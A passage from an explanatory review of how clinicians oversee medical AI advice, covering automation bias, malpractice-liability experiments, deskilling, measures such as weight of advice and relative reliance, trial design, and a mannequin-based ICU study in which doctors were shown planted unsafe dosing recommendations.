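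Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and had been trained to follow established classifications. These reasons justify their prescribing better than their final ratings of the drug's effect, because they could have judged that effect from the outcomes they had seen.

Another weakness is that no group of physicians received the same labels from a source other than an AI. In an earlier study that did not present the labels as the work of an AI, the team found the same pattern among members of the public. The experiments show that a wrong label can keep influencing people despite evidence against it, but not that an AI's label does so for longer than a colleague's would.

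Emergency doctors are in a worse position to learn than these participants were, because they often never hear what happens to patients after they leave the department.

#### Training and experience

Teaching doctors about AI is an obvious response. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group sound recommendations and gave the other recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

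The group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given only sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Its leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores was about 28 points in the three cases with errors.

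The trial shows that physicians were still far from immune to the AI's mistakes after 20 hours of training. Ashoo concludes that training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that, because every participant had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained physicians would have scored. Wrong advice may have misled one group, but right advice must also have helped the other, and the trial can't separate these two causes of the gap because no group worked unaided.

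In another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the harm, researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic AI and asked hundreds of clinicians to use it to diagnose the causes of patients' acute breathing problems. According to Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, even when it came with explanations.

Experience gives some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An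 emergency department that leaves its most junior doctors to check the AI at night therefore has reason to worry, though even the very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

Doctors also override AI advice that is correct. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest in highly trained experts. The first and last blocks of the heart-sound trial suggest that the same person can show both aversion and automation bias on the same day, so a hospital cannot fix either problem simply by urging doctors to trust AI more or less.

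Evidence from working clinics is thinner but more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the assessments of a chatbot that had interviewed the patient first. They could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's report from those of physicians who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught.

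### Acting against the AI

A doctor who is fairly sure that the dose is wrong may still let it through. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* asks that clinicians have knowledge, a practical way to intervene, time to assess the AI's output and authority to challenge it. Sterz and colleagues also require the first two. A triage nurse may have the knowledge but lack the authority. Even a senior doctor with that authority has to consider what happens if she overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong.

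She may then end up in the "moral crumple zone" that Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that blaming the nearest human for a failure she had little power to prevent protects the system and the organisation behind it.

The American Federation of State Medical Boards already has a policy, quoted by Ashoo, that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from the use of AI. Many doctors seem to accept this. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents said the clinician alone is responsible when a patient comes to harm and AI was involved, and none said the developer alone is responsible.

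#### What mock jurors decide

Fear of blame gives a doctor a reason to agree with the AI only if people would blame her more for overruling it than for following it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors that suggest people do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

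| What jurors learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. Jurors were more likely to find against her if she had overruled a correct AI than if she had used no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong made no significant difference compared with having no AI, unless jurors knew how rarely the AI missed anything, in which case they were more lenient. They were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they heard that half of its alarms were false. Bernstein suggests, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that without such information people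 tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

The jurors' reaction makes some sense, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed. But she has to decide before anyone knows whether the warning is correct. If she doubts it and overrules the AI, she risks a lawsuit that she would probably lose. If she goes along with a false alarm, the usual result is another scan, and patients rarely sue over that. So the law, as these jurors would apply it, discourages her from filtering out the AI's false alarms. Bernstein has the same worry when he speaks of "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order tests to protect themselves. Fear of blame, like a compulsory report after every override, means she has to be surer before she overrules the AI.

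*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, tested a way to reduce the penalty. Its 282 participants read about an emergency patient with a possible stroke. The AI correctly flagged bleeding in the patient's brain, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the damage permanent. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided against him, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

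Reading first did not improve accuracy for the judge-first group in the heart-sound trial. A hospital that adopted the practice could lower its doctors' legal risk without making its patients safer. It would also have to find time for a second reading while a stroke patient waits.

#### Whether liability rewards agreement

In the radiology experiments, the AI either found something or missed it. When an AI instead proposes a dose, harm can follow whether or not the doctor accepts it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied such a case, in which a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted the recommendation or given the other dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7,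 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

The researchers surveyed 1,202 American adults, who might sit on a jury, and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They also surveyed 1,358 German adults for comparison.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | Dose given | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
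|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, they judged both about equally. These results match those of the original American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). They also ease an older fear among legal scholars that malpractice law would deter physicians from following unusual but good AI advice.

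These comparisons mix the effect of the AI's support with the effect of the treatment itself. In both middle rows of the table, the patient received the non-standard dose, so comparing those rows isolates the effect of the AI's support. American adults rated the decision 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and German physicians rated it 0.76 points higher. German adults rated it about the same either way. So two of the three groups gave some credit for agreeing with the AI, apart from the credit they gave for standard care.

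The reward for accepting the AI's advice is modest. Every average in the table lies above the midpoint of the scale, so people found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. But accepting the advice did not count significantly against the physician in any of the three groups, and this asymmetry matters to a doctor in doubt. If she accepts the AI's advice to give a standard dose of noradrenaline and the patient dies, she can expect more sympathy than if she had rejected it and the patient had died on a dose she chose herself.

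All of this evidence comes from people judging a story, usually one short vignette. None of these experiments observed whether fear of a lawsuit changes what doctors do in practice. Bettelheim notes that few legal precedents exist. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

People blame hospitals too, which complicates Elish's account. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked people how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient. In their second experiment, with about 600 participants, the average score was 4.82 when a physician had acted alone and 5.59 when an AI had. It was 5.38 when a physician worked in sequence with the AI, not significantly lower than for the AI alone, and 4.87 when the two worked interactively, about the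 same as for a physician alone. A hospital that keeps a human in the loop mainly to protect its reputation would apparently gain little from a doctor who only signs off on the AI's output.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's irony can also develop slowly, because a doctor who lets the AI do the work practises less and may in time become worse at spotting its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths.

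Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, and something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. These explanations are more plausible because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Loss of skill alone would not obviously explain that, since the AI should have made up for at least part of the loss.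 Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. Some critics have suggested that the doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's highlight, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, and perhaps easier to reverse.

The distinction makes little difference to a patient examined without the AI. But it matters for oversight, because a doctor in the habit of waiting for the AI would be less likely to notice what it had missed, even while it was running.

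Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring doctors to judge first might help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in their trial. That is plausible, but the trial was too short to test it, at only 40 recordings. Judging first would also take extra time with every patient, and the benefit might appear only years later.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that trainees who learn a task with AI may never develop the expertise they would need to take over from it. A junior doctor who has always had software to propose the dose of noradrenaline has no earlier unaided performance for comparison, so a before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect what she had failed to learn.

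## How studies of human-machine teaming are designed

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns ward nurses if it predicts a collapse within the next few hours. The nurse then decides whether to call the rapid response team, intensive care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards. The vendor says the software is correct for 85% of patients. The other 15% are false alarms and patients who deteriorate without a warning, and the hospital wants to know how many of these mistakes its nurses would catch.

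### Comparison groups

In a simple study, researchers give the software to a random half of a group of nurses and ask all of them to assess the same patient records. The researchers also need to test the software alone to learn whether nurses using it are more accurate than the software by itself. Suppose nurses judge 65% of patients correctly without the software and 82% with it. A hospital might buy the software based on those results. But if the software alone judges 85% of the same patients correctly, the hospital would get more accurate judgments by sending its warnings straight to the rapid response team.

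*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* defines augmentation as people doing better with AI than without it, and synergy as the combination doing better than both people alone and AI alone. These scores show augmentation, because the nurses scored 17 points higher with the software than without it. They do not show synergy, because the nurses using the software scored 3 points lower than the software alone.

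Researchers can score the AI alone without extra participants by running it on the same records, but few report the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone. Only 171 of these, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments behind those 171 may differ systematically from the others. Pooled results on synergy therefore come from a small and perhaps unusual group of studies.

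Researchers also have to decide which patients deteriorated. They could count those who went on to have a cardiac arrest, but then an alert for a patient whom a nurse rescued in time would look like a false alarm. A panel of experts could judge the records instead, though the choice of experts can favour the AI. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with and without an AI. Both the AI alone and the assisted specialists beat the unaided specialists when the researchers scored them against the clinical standard used to train the AI. An AI has an advantage when the standard comes from the source it learned from, so a second standard is useful. Kraft and colleagues built one from the consensus of several annotators.

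### The AI's errors

A study of oversight needs an AI that makes enough mistakes. If the software is right about every patient in the study, a nurse who agrees with it without looking scores 100%, and so does a nurse who checks every record carefully, so their scores don't show who was checking. Researchers also can't measure how often nurses stop wrong outputs, because there are none. If the software is 85% accurate and each nurse reviews 40 records, each would see only six errors.

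In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a real model that was 86% accurate. They showed each person 16 reviews, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about eight. The errors were split equally between genuine reviews the model had called fake and fake reviews it had called genuine. A hospital testing software that warns of patient deterioration could likewise choose ten correct warnings, ten false alarms, ten patients who were rightly left without a warning and ten whose deterioration the software missed.

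Real errors resemble the ones nurses would meet at work, but planted errors let researchers control how many there are and how dangerous each one is. Researchers who plant errors should first check that clinicians agree on what counts as an error. For the simulated sepsis cases in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the researchers tested their safe and unsafe recommendations on doctors from a critical care research group, who agreed with the ratings 93% of the time. But errors that nearly every doctor recognises in a pilot are also easier to catch in the experiment, which can inflate the stop rate.

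#### How the share of errors changes the result

Suppose nurses using the software judge 88% of patients correctly when it is right and 48% when it is wrong, while without it they judge 65% correctly in both groups of patients. The results for the same nurses then depend on how many of the software's errors the researchers include.

| | Software right about 85% of records | Software right about 50% of records |
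|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 65% | 65% |
| Software alone | 85% | 50% |
| Nurses with software | 82% | 68% |
| Augmentation | Yes | Yes |
| Synergy | No | Yes |

In the right-hand column, the nurses achieve synergy mainly because the researchers have handicapped the software, so the hospital should not expect the same synergy on the ward. The 88% and 48% rates are more useful than either overall score because the hospital can combine them with the software's error rate among its own patients. This assumes that nurses respond to rare errors as they do to common ones.

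Overall scores can also hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of decisions in which people relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of decisions without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

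#### What to tell participants

The hospital could tell the nurses the vendor's 85% accuracy figure, as it probably would in real training. But if the software gets half the study's records wrong, that figure is false, like the 96% advertised in the heart-sound trial. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants a general idea of how the AI worked but no accuracy figure. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none on the 16 that counted, so they had little chance to work out how often the AI was wrong.

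If the researchers announce that they have planted errors, the nurses will look for them. Researchers usually compromise by telling the nurses beforehand that the software can make mistakes and explaining the planted errors afterwards.

### When participants see the advice

On a real ward, the warning would appear as soon as the nurse opened the record. A study that does the same is realistic, but it can't show what the nurse would have decided alone. If she calls the team after a correct warning, she may have changed her mind or may have been about to call anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore asked participants for a first answer, showed them the AI's advice, and then asked for a final answer. Researchers who study advice-taking call this a judge-advisor system.

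Asking a nurse for an answer before she sees the AI's advice takes time and may change the behaviour the study is trying to measure, because she may then look harder at the record or become reluctant to change her answer. In the sleep study, Kraft and colleagues offered the AI's help either from the start or as a check after a first pass. Help after the first pass made the specialists' counts of awakenings more accurate, but help from the start was faster and most of them preferred it. With only eight specialists, the study is too small to settle which is better.

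Studies can also collect unaided answers on a different day. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. After a two-week break, called a wash-out, they judged the images again with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

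The break makes people less likely to remember and defend their first answer. But experts who judge the same image twice often disagree with themselves, so some of that 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. A group that worked unaided both times would show how much of it is. The fixed order is also a weakness because the experts had already practised on the images by the time they got the AI.

### Weight of advice

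Whether to call the rapid response team is a yes-or-no decision. When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can also measure how far someone moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the team's doctor first orders fluid at 100 ml an hour. The AI recommends 300, and she settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 200 ml an hour between her first order and the advice, so the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had gone to 300. If she had cut the rate to 50, it would be −0.25, because she would have moved away from the advice.

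The weight of advice cannot be calculated from the final dose alone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final answer is close to the AI's may have moved a long way or may have been close already. In the simulated intensive care ward that Festor and colleagues used, doctors therefore stated a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation. They changed it in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Unlike the weight of advice, this count treats a small adjustment the same as complete adoption.

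People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues. In a study of British-style general practice, family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way on average. Moving halfway is usually sensible if the advice is independent of the first estimate and about as accurate, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of their error. A recommended dose deserves more weight if it comes from a much better adviser, and none if it is based on a faulty sensor. We therefore can't judge whether 54% is good or bad without knowing whether the advice was right, so a study of oversight should report the figure separately for safe and unsafe recommendations.

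The formula is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If they are equal, it divides by zero. If the doctor starts at 100, the AI recommends 105 and she settles on 110, the weight is 2, although she has hardly changed her estimate. To avoid these problems, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the gap is under five units and cuts off the remaining weights at 0 and 1. It averages within each person before averaging across people, so that someone with many usable cases does not count for more.

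Cutting off values can distort the average. If one doctor has a weight of −0.5 and another 0.5, the true average is 0, but replacing the negative value with 0 raises it to 0.25 and hides that the first doctor moved away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the doctor moved toward the advice or away from it. The doctor who cut her dose from 100 to 50 when the AI recommended 300 would score 50/(50 + 250), about 0.17, as if she had followed the advice a little.

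### Appropriate reliance

For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures. Both use only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person accepts right advice, out of all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer, out of all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

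Take one nurse who judges 40 patients, with software that is right about 20 of them and wrong about the other 20.

| First answer | Software | Patients | Nurse's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 13 | Right for all 13 |
| Wrong | Right | 7 | Accepts the advice for 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | Keeps her answer for 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Wrong for all 7 |

Her relative AI reliance is 4/7, or 57%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/13, or 69%. Her stop rate for wrong outputs is lower, at 9/20 or 45%, because it also counts the seven patients whom she and the software both misjudged. Relative self-reliance helps show whether the advice misled her. The stop rate is closer to what matters to patients, because they are no safer if the nurse makes the same mistake as the software independently.

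Both measures leave out cases in which the nurse and the software make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. In this example, those cases account for seven of the 14 patients she finally gets wrong. A nurse could score 100% on both measures and still get all of these patients wrong. Such correlated errors weaken a second check, so a study should report them as well.

People can become better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice, so a single score for "reliance" would mix a benefit with a harm. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to accept correct advice than people whose explanations only listed the important features. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

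In the hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations accepted correct advice 30% of the time and kept correct first answers 72% of the time. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the increase in accepting correct advice was statistically significant, and only barely. But participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, so keeping them is weak evidence of good judgement. These measures are more informative when participants are good at the task, which is a reason to recruit nurses for a study of nursing.

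### From written cases to real wards

So far, the nurses have judged written records, but the hospital could test them in more realistic settings.

| Setting | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette study: written or on-screen cases | Many identical cases, quickly and cheaply | No patient to examine, and nothing changes after a decision |
| Screen simulation: a computer patient who responds | Decisions have consequences, and time passes | More work to build, and still no bedside or colleagues |
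| High-fidelity simulation with a mannequin | Physical examination, conversation and interruptions | Few cases and few participants |
| Silent running beside real care | The AI's true error rate in the hospital's own patients | No information about oversight, because staff do not see the output |
| Live trial | Real staff, stakes and patients | Researchers cannot plant dangerous errors, and natural ones may be rare |

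*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used vignettes with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for 16 patients, sometimes unaided and sometimes after seeing what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation. Each case took about 80 seconds, and the study collected 1,376 decisions, compared with 228 in the mannequin study by Festor and colleagues, in which 38 doctors had six patients each.

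Nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how far the doses shifted from those of doctors who saw no advice. This method could show that the AI influenced doctors, but not whether it improved their decisions. They also acknowledge that a doctor treating a real patient would see how the patient responded to one dose before choosing the next. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the AI, which matters for studies in any setting that rely on self-reports. For example, if a hospital asked its nurses whether they would catch the software's mistakes, their answers could be sincere but badly misleading.

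In the mannequin study behind *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors reviewed each patient's data and examined the mannequin, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for the next hour's prescription. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that the AI should also be realistic, taking as long to respond as a real system, expressing uncertainty in the same way and failing in the same ways. They also value simulation because it can expose clinicians to AI errors without harming patients. Joint Activity Testing takes advantage of this by varying the AI's advice from very helpful to very misleading and measuring how well the clinician and AI perform together.

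A hospital can run the software silently on its own patients for a few months, with the output hidden from staff, to measure how often it is wrong there. Simulations don't provide this error rate, but the hospital can combine it with the nurses' stop rates from a simulation. A live trial is still necessary to find out whether the nurses behave the same way when they are busy and the patients are real. Live studies are in the minority. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 trials of people making decisions with and without an algorithm's advice, more than half of them in medicine. Three quarters of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used vignettes.

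#### What DECIDE-AI asks of early live studies

Hospitals usually start on a small scale when they first let an AI influence real care. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers this early live evaluation, including safety and human factors. Two companion guidelines cover later trials, SPIRIT-AI for their protocols and CONSORT-AI for their results.

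DECIDE-AI has 17 reporting items specific to AI and ten general ones. Under these items, researchers should describe the users as well as the patients, including how they recruited and trained the users. They should give the software version, explain how its output appeared to users, and report any changes they made to the software during the study. They should also report how often significant errors occurred, what seems to have caused them, whether anyone could correct them, and how they might have affected patients.

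The item most relevant to oversight covers how often users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether its advice changed their minds. Another covers learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with experience. A comparison group is optional because small early studies seldom have enough patients to show a benefit.

The guideline governs what researchers report, so a weak study can still follow it. A team that never looked at learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why. The item on agreement does not require separate figures for right and wrong recommendations. The hospital could therefore report that its nurses agreed with the software 90% of the time without showing whether they caught most of its errors or none of them.

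### Why 2,000 judgements are not 2,000 pieces of evidence

If 50 nurses each judge 40 patients, the study has 2,000 judgements. But a cautious nurse will tend to call the team for many of her patients, and a confident one for few. Her second judgement therefore partly repeats what the first has already revealed about her. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

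Here m is the number of judgements per person, and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 2,000 judgements carry about as much information as 408 independent ones (2,000/4.9). An analysis that ignored the correlation would make the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be, because their width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent judgements.

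The trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed had a median of 89 participants and a median of 28 decisions per participant. The table shows what a trial of that size could gain from doubling either number, if ρ is 0.1.

| People | Judgements each | Total | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 28 | 2,492 | 674 |
| 89 | 56 | 4,984 | 767 |
| 178 | 28 | 4,984 | 1,347 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the useful information, while doubling the number of cases adds 14%. The 89 people could never provide more than the equivalent of 890 independent judgements, however many cases they judged. This is inconvenient for studies of clinicians, because it is harder to recruit clinicians than to write cases.

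The formula applies when each nurse works either with the software or without it. If every nurse does both, the researchers can compare each nurse's results with and without the software, which largely cancels out consistent differences between nurses. The formula also doesn't account for the number of different patients. Even if hundreds of doctors judged the same six simulated patients, the result would still depend heavily on which six the researchers had written.

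### Learning and carry-over

A study needs fewer participants if each nurse works both with and without the software, but this design assumes that using the software for one patient does not affect how she judges the next. She may check less after a month of good warnings, or ignore the warnings after a month of false alarms. Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review by Wang and Baiocchi examined whether the AI's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after its removal, although every trial exposed someone to it more than once.

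They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose the study runs for ten weeks, and in the last week the nurses' accuracy depends on their history with the software:

| History | Patients judged correctly in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had the software | 65% |
| First gets it in week 10 | 82% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 78% |
| Had it for nine weeks, then lost it | 60% |

The immediate effect compares nurses who have just received the software with those who have never had it, and is +17 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with new ones, and is −4. Their sum is the global effect, which compares long-term users with nurses who have never had the software, and is +13. The skilling effect compares nurses who have lost the software with those who never had it. Here it is −5, which would suggest that the nurses who lost the software had also lost some skill. The Polish colonoscopy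 study could not isolate this effect, because it had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout the same months.

A negative habituation effect could mean that the nurses have started to follow the software blindly or that they have begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which, and measuring separate stop rates for right and wrong outputs would also help. Blind agreement lowers the stop rate for wrong outputs, while ignoring the software raises the stop rate for right ones.

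A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would measure all four effects. Researchers would randomly assign nurses to have the software throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or start with it and lose it partway through. The times at which nurses gain or lose it would vary. With ten weekly steps, there are 20 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 20 nurses, and far more for a precise answer.

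The simpler alternative is to show or hide the software's output at random for each patient, as about a fifth of the trials did. In a long trial, this can misestimate the software's effect. Suppose that constant use eventually makes a nurse 20 percentage points more likely to follow the software, whether it is right or wrong. If she sees its output for only half her patients, the habit grows half as strong, and she becomes only 10 points more likely to follow it. With software that is right 85% of the time, following it on 100 more patients turns 85 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 70. The trial misses 10 points of the increase in following, so it understates the software's effect on accuracy by 7 points.

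In the same example, constant use raises accuracy by 14 points, but the rate at which nurses stop wrong outputs falls by 20 points. A trial that reported only accuracy would show an improvement even though the nurses had become worse at oversight.

The double wedge removes this bias but gives less precise estimates. In simulations of growing automation bias, Wang and Baiocchi found that it estimated the global effect better than randomising each decision once a trial had about 175 participants, if the carry-over was as strong as in this example. With carry-over a quarter as strong, the trial needed about 3,700 participants. Randomising each decision would therefore give a better estimate of the global effect in a typical trial of 89 people, but it could not separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions. The design recommendations also apply only to software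 that gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, which excludes most systems built on large language models.

A nurse who no longer has the software may also hear what it shows from a colleague on the same ward. The hospital can avoid this by assigning whole wards to each schedule, but then m in the design effect becomes the number of judgements per ward. With ten wards, 500 judgements on each and a correlation of only 0.02 within wards, the 5,000 judgements provide about as much information as 455 independent ones.

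## Simulated intensive care: doctors given unsafe advice

The stop rates in the earlier calculation, 83% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, come from 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Festor and colleagues gave each doctor six patients with sepsis, all played by the same mannequin, and an AI's advice on intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, the standard vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The researchers had invented the AI and written its advice, which included four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones for each doctor. They told the doctors that the AI had done well on past patient records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors could get used to the room and start to trust the system.

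### One patient, from examination to veto

One of the six patients was a 33-year-old woman whose heart valves were infected and leaking badly. Fluid was already collecting in her lungs, and she was receiving a small dose of noradrenaline (0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The doctor read the handover note and the paper chart, looked at the monitor and examined the mannequin. An experimenter played the bedside nurse and answered questions with standard replies.

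The doctor then chose an hourly rate for each treatment, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and decided whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). The AI's recommendation appeared only after this, on a large screen beside the bed, with four explanations. In the safe version, the AI recommended 30 ml of fluid an hour and 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline. In the unsafe version, it recommended 278 ml and 0.47 micrograms, nearly 12 times the patient's current dose of noradrenaline. That much noradrenaline would narrow her blood vessels, and her heart pumping against them would push more blood back through the leaking valves and drive more fluid into her lungs.

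The doctor rated how far she agreed with the AI, then restated her doses, her confidence and whether she wanted help. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given to the patient automatically. The stop rates come from this question. The researchers worded it to separate doctors who merely preferred another dose from those who thought the AI's dose was a threat to the patient.

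That question describes a human on the loop, because the dose would go ahead unless the doctor stepped in. But the researchers asked every doctor this question about every patient. A doctor watching a real automatic pump would have to think of the question herself, perhaps while busy with someone else, so 83% may be too high for a real pump.

### Stopping the AI and asking for help

The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, rather than 83%, for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones. The 92% also includes doctors who would not have stopped the unsafe dose but had asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% includes only those who would have stopped the safe dose. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

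| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI | 63 (83%) | 44 (29%) |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 43 (57%) | 55 (36%) |
| Either of these | 70 (92%) | Not reported, but between 36% and 65% |

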